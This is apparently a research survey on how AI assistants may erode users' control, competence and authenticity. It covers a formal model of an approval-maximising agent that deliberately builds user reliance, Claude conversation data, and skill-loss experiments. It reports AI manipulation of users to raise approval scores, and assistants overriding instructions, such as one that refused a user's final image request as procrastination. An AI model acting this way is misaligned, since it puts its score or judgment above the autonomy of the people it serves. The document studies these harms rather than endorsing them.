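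An agent that always answered would get an approval of 1 in every round. The cultivating agent gets less than that in the first round, the same in the second and more from the third onward. By the fourth round, its discounted total is also higher. Over the whole relationship, its total is about 13.8, compared with 10 for always answering. The first cultivating message lowers the score by 0.10 at first and adds 0.90 later. The 21st adds 0.109 later, and a 22nd would add only 0.098.

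In Oberman's example, both messages recommend the easy option, so what the pupil actually gets falls along with what she can guarantee. By round 22 she does the exercise she values on about one evening in nine, while her approval has more than doubled. The answer counts as useful even though it recommends something worthless to her, because *q* only measures how much she approves of the message.

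From round 22 onwards, the best action for approval no longer conflicts with control, because neither message can lower her reliance and answering doesn't raise it. Someone who began watching then would see an agent giving its most useful answers to a very satisfied user. The two did conflict in rounds 1 to 21, and the reliance she developed in those rounds remains.

How much control she loses depends heavily on the agent's patience. With everything else unchanged, the formulas give these results:

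| Discount factor | Horizon in rounds | Rounds of cultivation | Final reliance | Final guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 21 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 44 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

These horizons are short because a single message closes a tenth of the gap to full reliance. If it closed only a hundredth (*n* = 0.01), the threshold would rise from 0.5 to about 0.91, which corresponds to a horizon of 11 rounds. The same scoring rule could therefore be harmless in an assistant that retains nothing about its users after each short session, but harmful in one that works with the same users for years. This is why Oberman also considers limits on reliance and regular resets of the relationship.

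Reliance that fades makes the agent only slightly less likely to cultivate, and it can make cultivation permanent. With *d* = 0.05 and the other numbers unchanged, the patience threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Constant cultivation now moves reliance towards *n*/(*n* + *d*), or two-thirds, where each message adds as much reliance as fades. Oberman computed that the best policy at γ = 0.9 is to cultivate whenever reliance is below about 0.74. Reliance never gets that high, so the agent never stops. The person keeps a guarantee of about a third, which is better than 0.11, but gets the less useful message every round.

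### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends entirely on the approval bonus, which is an assumption. Without the bonus (*a* = 0), the patience threshold is 1, which no discount factor below 1 exceeds, so the agent never cultivates. Oberman justifies the bonus on the grounds that people who defer check less. That reason is plausible for answers whose faults are hard to see, but a user who has stopped checking may also be angrier when something goes badly wrong. If heavy reliance lowered approval on balance, the agent would have no reason to build it.

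A higher cost *c* has the opposite effect and raises the threshold. If a cultivating message loses no approval, the threshold is zero, and any positive weight on the future is enough to make the agent cultivate reliance. If users prefer the cultivating message to the plain answer from the start, even an agent that gives the future no weight will cultivate reliance, so a short horizon doesn't protect them.

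In the model, reliance depends only on the agent's messages, not on the quality of its advice or any decision by the person. Oberman chose this deliberately, to find out what remains guaranteed in the worst case. But real people tend to follow advice that has worked for them, so good answers would also build reliance, and control could decline even under an agent that never cultivated reliance. Bad advice would drive people away, which would limit the harm. The model therefore probably exaggerates how long people keep following harmful advice, and it leaves out the reliance that ordinary good service creates.

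A single number also doesn't show how reliance varies by subject. A reliance of 0.5 could mean that a person follows half the advice she gets on every subject, or that she follows all of it on money and none on friendship. An agent that wanted to know how far it could steer her would need to know her reliance on each subject, and so would anyone trying to protect her. Oberman accepts that the number is a crude simplification but expects the results to hold for other rules in which reliance grows more slowly as it approaches its limit and fades with disuse.

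Finally, the person in the model either follows the advice or ignores it, and never learns from it. A real driver told to leave the motorway might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a different way round. Someone who learns from advice in this way can guarantee at least as much as the model implies, so the figures may overstate her loss. Learning makes no difference at the extremes, because with no reliance she loses nothing, and with full reliance she never uses her own plan, however clever it is. Oberman leaves open whether the guarantee for someone who learns falls steadily as reliance increases between those extremes.

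### A well-meaning adviser

Suppose the pupil's reliance has reached 0.89, and from then on the agent recommends what she would have chosen herself. She does the hard exercise every evening and gets the full value of 1. But she can still guarantee only 0.11, because if the agent started recommending the easy exercise, she would do it on almost nine evenings in ten.

An agent could produce this situation without ever giving her bad advice. In the model, a message can build her reliance while recommending what she would have done anyway. If the agent sent only such messages, comparing her choices with those she would have made alone would show no difference.

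One verdict is that the pupil's autonomy has suffered, even though everything is going well. Oberman takes the measure of control from Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. On this view, the agent's kindness is no substitute for the guarantee, because she couldn't resist if the kindness stopped. It could stop without any ill will, since the company might replace the model overnight or start to score it on something else, and she would go on following the model's advice.

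The opposite view is that she has lost nothing that matters, because she does what she wants to do and would endorse it if asked. Sharma and colleagues take a position close to this. They judge deference by whether it leads someone to false beliefs, to judgments that are not her own or to actions that conflict with her values, and do not count it as disempowering in itself. Many patients, for example, are right to defer to their doctors. Oberman's own overall index of disempowerment is also zero here, because the lost guarantee is offset by an equal amount for the agent's good behavior.

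The more convincing verdict depends largely on how quickly the pupil could stop following the advice. The guarantee assumes that her reliance stays at its current level however bad the advice becomes. If she would notice within three evenings and ignore the agent from then on, she would lose at most three evenings, and saying that the agent dominates her would be an exaggeration. If she couldn't recognize bad advice, or had nobody else to ask, the worst-case figure would be much closer to her real position. The same reliance is therefore more worrying for medical or legal questions than for choosing an exercise.

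A well-meaning adviser may also stop doing what a person asks when she changes her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that override a user's current instruction based on the picture of her they have built up over time. In one public report, a user asked for one more image as a final attempt. The assistant listed the earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused.

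Yang also ran an experiment with 360 participants. When the assistant wrote a letter of suspension instead of the cancellation it had been told to write, 75% sent it. Many of them may have come to accept suspension, but 11 said they still wanted to cancel. When the assistant objected openly, fewer participants completed the task, but the letters they sent matched the instruction. The experiment did not measure reliance or approval, but it suggests that an adviser's good intentions do little to protect a person who has stopped checking what it writes.

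### Dependence in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of lost autonomy in about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One language model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, which left about 110,000. A larger one then rated these on a scale from none to severe, for three kinds of risk:

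- *Reality distortion potential*: the conversation could give the user false beliefs.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her own values.

Action distortion potential comes closest to reliance in Oberman's sense. In one group of severe cases, users asked the assistant what to say before almost every message to a romantic interest. They sent its text with little or no change and came straight back for the next message.

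Severe cases were rare. The most common type, reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, 0.076% would still be 76,000 conversations.

The rates varied by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%. An average over all conversations would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for people who use the assistant for personal decisions.

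The study also recorded signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted on the assistant's guidance in ways that conflicted with their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant drafted and later regretted it, and a typical complaint was "it wasn't me". The figure is probably an underestimate, since people who regret a message may not come back and tell the assistant.

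Sharma and colleagues used a separate rating for users who seemed to need the assistant to function. From summaries of 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence, they estimated that about a quarter involved users who had no working support from other people. The worst case in Oberman's model is more realistic for these users than for the pupil, because they have nobody to turn to if the advice gets worse.

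These rates are approximate. On a test set of 50 conversations, the model's ratings exactly matched a human's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The model also judged each conversation on its own, so the data can show that someone depends heavily on the assistant, but not whether weeks of earlier conversations caused this. In many cases the users themselves asked for verdicts and scripts, whereas the person Oberman describes never chooses to rely.

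Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. For example, if better models fail less often at coding, fewer programmers may complain, and personal conversations will then make up a larger share of the ratings. The trend is consistent with individual users growing more reliant, but it is not evidence for that explanation over the others.

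### Whether users reward it

Conversations with at least moderate potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than the 79.8% average for all rated conversations. A company that trained a model on such ratings could therefore be rewarding the behaviour that puts users' autonomy at risk.

Sharma and colleagues give several cautions about this finding. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked something other than the risky part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings are also not typical of all users. In addition, the share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, while risky conversations became more common. Risky conversations would therefore score above the average for the whole period even if users liked them no better than other conversations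 in the same month.

In Oberman's model, the approval bonus means that a person who relies more on the assistant gives the *same* answer a higher rating. The Claude data can't isolate this effect because both the users and the answers differ. Perhaps dependent users rate more generously, which would support the bonus. Or perhaps almost everyone prefers a confident verdict to a careful one, in which case the cultivating message wouldn't lower the immediate rating. The second possibility is at least as troubling, since it would give even a short-sighted agent a reason to cultivate reliance. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to compare ratings of the same answers from people who differ only in how much they rely on the assistant.

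Users gave a thumbs up much less often than average in conversations with signs that someone had already acted against their own values, probably because many of them had come to regret what they did. They gave one more often than average when there were signs that someone had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users went on believing them. Users therefore seem to penalize the harms they notice, and gradually losing the habit of overruling an assistant is easy to miss.

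Sharma and colleagues say that their results could also reflect a "robust human desire to defer". A tired parent who asks for a decision may be right to want one. If users do want to defer, the high ratings would fairly reflect what they value, and an assistant that kept handing decisions back would be serving somebody else's idea of autonomy. But the ratings record only how users felt at the time, and someone can be glad to hand over one decision and still object later to having handed over most of them.

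Subjects such as mental health and personal relationships also had more risky conversations in months when they were more popular. The monthly correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, compared with −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that users seek out such conversations. The two quantities could have risen together for unrelated reasons, and Sharma and colleagues show that the same pattern could arise even if users disliked the risky behaviour in every subject but disliked it less in some than in others.

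Developers rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They often use a *preference model*, a model that learns to predict which replies people prefer and then supplies the reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited the assistant to take over a judgment or decision, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the preference model scored highest. The share of selected replies that took over changed little as the number of samples grew. It should have risen if the preference model tended to score such replies higher.

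The result is only slightly more reassuring than the raw ratings. The preference model neither rewarded nor penalized taking over decisions. A second language model judged which replies took over, and it sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, so the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. The test also scored only single replies, so it could not detect any later gain from a more reliant user, which is what drives Oberman's result. The test does suggest that taking over a decision lowers approval only slightly with this preference model. If taking over also builds reliance, then *c* is small, and an approval bonus would affect even a modestly patient agent.

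In individual cases the preference could be clear. One artificial user, who had a report due at five and hadn't eaten, asked the assistant to "just decide for me". Two replies gave much the same advice, to eat first and then return to the report. The one written as a set of orders scored 0.84, while the one that ended by asking the user what seemed more doable scored −0.14. Sharma and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the problem, so it is not typical of the whole set. Many people would also prefer the reply that the preference model scored higher.

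## Abilities that decay although nothing rewards the decay

In by-product erosion, a person loses an ability although the agent gains nothing from the loss. Oberman's agent, by contrast, builds reliance because reliance raises the approval it receives.

By-product erosion differs from the earlier cases in how the agent's future score depends on the person's skill. Let *V*(*s*) be the highest total score that the agent can still obtain from a person with skill *s*. If *V* falls as *s* rises, the agent has a reason to make the person less skilled. If *V* rises with *s*, lost skill eventually lowers the agent's score, much as lost trust lowers the score of a recommender that shows clickbait. An agent that plans far enough ahead will then protect the skill. In by-product erosion, *V* is the same at every level of skill, so planning further ahead gives the agent no reason to protect the skill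 or reduce it. The person loses skill when the action that raises the score also takes away practice.

### A rising score and a falling skill

In an invented example, a pupil's skill *s* is the share of homework problems she would get right alone, and it starts at 0.6. In each period she hands a share *h* of her homework to the assistant, which gets 95% of it right, and does the rest herself. The score is the share of all the problems that are right:

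$$\text{score}_t = (1-h_t)\,s_t + 0.95\,h_t.$$

She forgets a twentieth of her skill in each period, and practice adds up to 0.05, depending on how much of the work she does:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.95\,s_t + 0.05\,(1-h_t).$$

She hands over nothing at first and a tenth more in each period after that.

| Period | Share handed over | Score | Skill | Skill without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
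| 1 | 0.1 | 0.653 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.697 | 0.634 | 0.639 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.735 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.767 | 0.645 | 0.674 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.796 | 0.643 | 0.690 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.824 | 0.636 | 0.706 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.882 | 0.608 | 0.735 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.950 | 0.563 | 0.761 |

The score rises in every period, while skill peaks in period 4 and then declines. Subtracting *s*ₜ from both sides of the second formula gives the turning point:

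$$s_{t+1} - s_t = 0.05\,(1 - h_t - s_t).$$

Skill therefore falls whenever *h* is greater than 1 − *s*. In period 3 she hands over 0.30 of the work, below the limit of about 0.36, so she still improves. In period 4 she hands over 0.40, above the limit of about 0.35, and her skill starts to fall. A stronger pupil has more to forget and reaches this point sooner. At a skill of 0.9, handing over more than a tenth of the work is enough to cause a decline. If the share stopped rising, skill would settle at 1 − *h*, so a pupil who always handed over 40% would eventually return to 0.6.

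As long as her skill is below 0.95, handing over more work raises the current score but lowers her skill in the next period. Maximizing the score therefore conflicts with preserving her competence right away, and the divergence point is period 0. She falls behind her baseline in period 2 but does not fall below her starting level until period 9, so a school that compared her only with her first test would find nothing wrong before then.

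Her lost skill lowers the score while she still does part of the work. The effect is largest in period 7, when the score is about 0.03 lower than if she had kept the skill of an unassisted pupil. By period 10 the effect is zero, because none of her own work counts any more.

Now suppose the assistant chooses how much to take over and maximizes its discounted total. Its best plan is either to do everything from the start or to leave all the work to her. Leaving it to her is better only if

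$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{0.4}{1-0.95\,\gamma} > \frac{0.95}{1-\gamma},$$

which requires γ above about 0.993, or a horizon of roughly 140 periods. An agent that patient wants her to practise, because she will eventually do better than 95%. A less patient agent takes over everything, and its total no longer depends on her skill at all. With an assistant that never made mistakes, no horizon would be long enough, since the pupil could at best equal it. Making the assistant more accurate can therefore remove the score's only reason to favour teaching.

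The example assumes that she learns nothing from work she hands over, although a pupil can learn something from reading a good solution. Experiments are needed to measure how much ability she loses in practice.

### Practising with help and working without it

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI assistants with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only books and notes, some had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version of it. The tutoring version had correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

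Pupils with only books and notes averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. The plain chatbot raised practice marks by about 14 points but lowered exam marks by about 5 points (17%). The tutoring version raised practice marks by 36 points and left exam marks almost unchanged.

A company that chose between the two chatbots by practice marks would have picked the tutoring version, which was also better for the pupils. The tutoring version's lead in practice marks probably depended on the plain chatbot's mistakes. When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot for the answers, it got only about half of the problems right. Their estimates imply that on problems it always solved, it would have raised practice marks by about 36 points, compared with 34 for the tutoring version. With a more accurate model, practice marks might no longer have favoured the version that protects learning.

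The chatbot's mistakes do not explain the lower exam marks very well, because errors in its reasoning on a practice problem had no clear further effect on the matching exam problem. Pupils most often just asked the chatbot for the answer. Bastani and colleagues therefore conclude that the pupils did worse mainly because they had skipped the work.

Adults can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. All 26 programmers with the assistant finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it, but those with the assistant were not significantly faster on average. They also scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about 15 percentage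 points, although the paper gives it as 17%.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without the assistant had run into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what caused them, while the typical programmer with it had met only one. Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz result |
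|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Programmers who handed over everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts, and they scored 26 points lower on the quiz. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the programmers who asked about concepts may already have been better or more interested.

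### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also examined whether people stop trying. They recruited 1,222 people for three randomized experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. One group practised with GPT-5, which had the solution to every problem, then lost access to it without warning and was given three more problems. The other group worked without AI throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

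| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not weak participants who had copied the AI's answers. The second experiment excluded people based on an unaided test at the start, and the difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment. The evidence that people do worse without AI after using it is therefore stronger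 than the evidence that they give up sooner.

In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. All the groups had done similarly well at the start, but people again chose how to use the assistant, so the way they used it may not have caused the difference.

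Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so working alone feels harder and the assistant becomes more attractive the next time. If so, the share of work that people hand over could grow without any encouragement from the agent, as it does in the homework example. The experiments didn't test this explanation. People may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing their help halfway through. The other group in the second experiment also lost a side panel, but it contained only worked examples they had already seen.

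### Skills never learned and skills lost

All these experiments tested people right after a short session, so they provide little evidence about whether an ability fades over months. The Turkish pupils and the programmers mostly failed to learn something they would otherwise have learned, which puts them below their baseline but doesn't show a decline. Liu and colleagues tested fractions, which most adults have seen before, but fifteen minutes is too short to forget them. Missed practice and lower effort are more likely explanations for the result.

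Evidence about skills that people already had is harder to obtain. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite among earlier work on deskilling, examined the risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after exposure to AI. It was observational, so differences in patients or working conditions could also affect the results. The fall in exam scores that Strömberg and colleagues estimated over months and years has a similar weakness, because the pupils chose whether to take up AI. Only the short studies, then, are randomized. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure learning but do not cover AI use at large, while records of use cover it but do not show what people learn. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

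Some studies find that AI helps people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports learning gains in mathematics of 17% with help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help, in a comparison with 274 participants. The difference between ChatGPT's help and help written by human tutors was not statistically significant. This fits the earlier result that undergraduates who studied with AI in a supervised session still did better a week later. Help can add to learning when it explains the work and the learner still has to do it.

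The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that effects did not differ significantly with the length of the intervention, the type of task or the version of the model. Steadily accumulating harm might produce worse results in longer studies, but finding no significant difference is weak evidence against such harm, especially if few of the studies lasted long enough to detect it.

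User ratings are unlikely to make up for what the score omits. In Turkey, pupils with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the tutoring version thought they had done significantly better, although they had not. The programmers judged themselves more accurately, and the group with AI reported learning less. Yet both groups of programmers said they enjoyed the tasks, so a company that asked only about enjoyment would have missed the loss even among people who had noticed it.

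### Serving what people intend

Mitelut and colleagues go much further than these experiments, claiming that systems aligned with human intent remove human agency, even if the systems are truthful and do not seek power. They argue that a system that must keep satisfying people will learn that people with simpler goals are easier to satisfy. People may not notice the change or object to it, they add, because the feeling of being in control is unreliable. They therefore want the objective to include a separate term for agency.

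Their definition starts with the goals that are open to a person and would contribute to her well-being. Her agency at time *t* is the sum of their values:

$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t}).$$

The value *f*(*g*) depends on how much the goal would benefit her and how able she is to achieve it, so it combines control with competence. Mitelut and colleagues recognize that a big gain in one goal could then justify the complete loss of another. To prevent this, they evaluate an action *a* by a weighted sum,

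$$K'(F_t, a) = \sum_i U_i(a)\, f(g_{i,t+1}),$$

where *U*ᵢ is 1 if goal *i* keeps or gains value and a penalty factor ζᵢ if it loses value. A fuller version adds up the goals of everyone the action affects. The agent then maximizes the approval it expects from people plus this sum.

The penalty fails in the case it is meant for. Suppose a student could become a doctor or a musician, and each goal has a value of 10. An action raises the value of medicine to 21 and makes music impossible. The formula applies ζ to the value that remains, so the lost goal contributes ζ × 0, which is zero whatever ζ is. The action therefore scores 21, while leaving both goals alone scores 20. Subtracting more than a tenth of the value lost would bring the action's score below 20.

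The simulations, which do not use this formula, model a person who repeatedly chooses among four options with the same long-run reward. When only random influences changed how much she valued each option, she kept choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI system that recommended the option it expected her to value most and slightly raised that option's value to her. This nudge was 200 times weaker than the random influences, but after 10,000 steps she chose that option almost every time. A system that knew only her initial values also narrowed her choices, but less.

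Such a weak nudge can matter because it adds up if it always goes in the same direction, while random steps mostly cancel out. Ten thousand random steps of equal size typically move a value by about 100 steps. A nudge one two-hundredth the size of a step, repeated ten thousand times in the same direction, moves it by 50 steps. Once an option is ahead, the system is also more likely to recommend it again.

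The simulation is a useful warning about small, consistent influences, but it is not evidence that a system aligned with human intent would learn to exert them, because the nudge was built into the simulation. A system that nudged people towards neglected options would probably have spread their choices instead. The person also keeps all four options and only stops choosing three of them. That may damage her authenticity, if she would reject the influence, but it leaves her control intact. Her total reward also rises, because she comes to value the recommended option more. A system that could plan ahead would therefore have a reason to narrow her choices deliberately, as Bob's does when it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the simulation is not a clear case of by-product erosion.

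The homework example counts against the claim that the loss is inevitable, because a sufficiently patient assistant maximizes its score by letting the pupil practise until she outperforms the assistant. Whether a system depletes agency depends on what it gains from capable people and how far ahead it plans. The argument still supports the narrower claim that an objective with no term for agency gives a system no reason to protect agency at the expense of its score.

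### The driver who cannot read a map

One could object that a decline in skill is not always harmful. A driver who has used satellite navigation for years may no longer be able to plan a route with a map, but she still goes where she wants, perhaps to more places than before.

The objection is right about most drivers. They choose the destination, and the device only supplies the route. If it takes them to the wrong town, they will notice, and they can switch to another app or ask someone. A failure usually just makes them late. Their competence has declined, but they have kept their control and authenticity, and many people would knowingly make the same trade.

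If she drives an ambulance in an area without a signal, however, she needs the skill when the device fails, and losing it reduces what she can bring about. Pilots are in a similar position. Bastani and colleagues mention that overreliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it as little as possible.

People also need some skills to judge the help they receive. A driver can see that she is in the wrong town, but a programmer who cannot find faults may not realize that the assistant's code is wrong. The debugging gap that Shen and Tamkin found is therefore more worrying than a gap in typing speed would be. People need other skills to learn new ones. A calculator can add fractions, but a pupil who never understands them will struggle with algebra, as Liu and colleagues point out. If the driver also let the device decide where to go, she would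 lose practice in making up her own mind, which could affect her authenticity as well.

Consent also matters, because the driver knows roughly what she has given up, whereas the Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot thought they had learned as much as everyone else. A general-purpose assistant also takes over more than one skill. When her navigation fails, the driver can still read road signs and ask a stranger for directions. Someone who has relied on an assistant for reading, planning and difficult conversations may find that the skills she would fall back on have weakened too.

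## What detecting the divergence would require

A company that has only the scores cannot tell whether its assistant teaches pupils or does their work for them. In the homework example, a pupil named Anna hands over a tenth more of her work to her assistant in each period. Her classmate Beth has a tutoring assistant that never supplies an answer, but explains so well that Beth, working on her own, gets the same share of problems right as Anna.

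| Period | Score of both pupils | Anna's skill | Beth's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.697 | 0.634 | 0.697 |
| 5 | 0.796 | 0.643 | 0.796 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.563 | 0.950 |

Their scores match in every period, so no analysis of the scores could tell the two apart, however many were collected. Each score depends on two unknowns, the pupil's skill *s* and the share *h* of the work that she hands over. A score of 0.796 fits any skill from 0, if she hands over 84% of the work, to 0.796, if she hands over none. Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when different values of it would produce the same data.

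Usage logs help until Anna hands over everything. If the company knows *h*, it can work out her skill as (score − 0.95*h*)/(1 − *h*). When *h* reaches 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, because the data no longer depend on her skill. Ratings are just as ambiguous. In the advice model, an approval of 1.89 could come from an ordinary answer to someone with a reliance of 0.89, or from a much better answer to someone who doesn't rely on the assistant at all.

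Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a related limit for predictive models. A company cannot tell from its data whether another model would do better once people had responded to it, because all the data come from people who responded to the current model.

To detect the divergence, the company needs a measure of autonomy that is not part of the score, and a baseline to compare it with. It also needs enough people and time to see a difference, and someone has to judge whether the difference is harmful.

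### Measuring control

Researchers on artificial agents often measure control by *empowerment*, which *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register. *Empowerment* (2013) treats the agent's influence on its surroundings and its ability to perceive that influence as equally necessary. Applied to a person in situation *x*, the formula is

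$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

*A* is her action and *S′* is the later state. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S′*) is the number of bits that someone who saw the later state would learn about her action. Her empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways she could choose her actions. If she can press four buttons with four different results, her empowerment is 2 bits. If the buttons have only two different results, it is 1 bit, and if they all have the same result, it is 0. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out, this is a score of her situation, not a prediction of what she will do.

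The guaranteed value in the advice model measures control in terms of what she cares about. Oberman writes it as

$$W_u(x, e) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x, e),$$

where *e* is her reliance and *V* is the value, by her standard *u*, of following her best plan π while the agent sends the messages σ that are worst for her.

The two measures can disagree. In the advice model, the pupil still intends to do the hard exercise each evening when her reliance has reached 0.89. The hard exercise is worth 1 to her and the easy one is worth 0.

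| What the adviser recommends | Value she gets | Value she can guarantee | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the easy exercise | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Always the hard exercise | 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Whatever she already intends | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |

Empowerment is the same for the first two advisers because it doesn't depend on what the exercises are worth to the pupil, and under both advisers her intention hardly affects what she does. Empowerment rises to the full 1 bit when the adviser follows her intention, because it depends on how the adviser behaves now. The guarantee stays at 0.11 because it depends on how the adviser could behave. The guarantee is therefore more useful to someone worried about a future change of model, and empowerment to someone who wants to know whether the pupil is deciding how she spends her evenings.

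Oberman objects to empowerment because a loss in bits does not measure how much of what a person cares about she can still attain. Choosing among a hundred television channels counts as 6.6 bits, and choosing whether to leave school counts as 1. Another measure, POWER, takes the best result a person could achieve for each of many possible goals and averages them. It depends on how likely the researcher assumes each goal to be, and it gives a high score to someone who gets rich rewards whatever she does. Oberman instead ranks one position as at least as powerful as another if it allows every future that the other allows. All reasonable measures agree where this ranking applies, but it often cannot compare two positions, such as those of a rich person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel.

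A researcher needs to know the person's options, aims and reliance to calculate the guarantee exactly, but reliance alone gives an upper limit on her loss. Oberman proves that a person with reliance *e* loses at most *e*/(1 − γ)² of the value she could attain alone. With γ = 0.9, the most she could have is 10, and a reliance of 0.05 limits her loss to 5. At a reliance of 0.1 the limit is 10, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss. Measuring reliance is therefore a useful check on control only while reliance is very low.

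Both measures miss authenticity. In the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, a person who stops choosing three of her four options still has 2 bits of empowerment. Both measures can also miss a loss of competence. Oberman holds the person's unaided ability fixed, so the guarantee does not account for skill she loses through lack of practice unless someone measures that ability again.

### Measuring competence and the assistant's behaviour

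A test taken without the assistant measures competence directly, as the exams in Turkey did. It should use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as the ones the assistant helped with. The test measures what a pupil can do without help, which may differ from what she does when help is available. Someone who could solve 80% of her homework alone may still give all of it to the assistant. The test also doesn't measure whether she could leave the service, or whether her aims are her own.

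If a company uses the test to choose between versions of its assistant, the test becomes part of the proxy. The chosen version may then raise scores on that test without improving related skills much, so the company also needs a test that it doesn't use to choose between versions.

Authenticity has no equivalent test, but researchers can examine whether an assistant's behaviour seems likely to protect it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for six kinds of behaviour, using 500 simulated user messages for each. OpenAI's model o3 scored the replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting points for faults.

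| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value above a common one such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
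| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

In one test of learning, a statistics student wanted to know why a measure of fit kept falling, but asked the assistant not to explain it directly. A model that asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment scored 10, while one that explained the answer scored 0. The typical reply to such requests gave a detailed explanation and then the answer.

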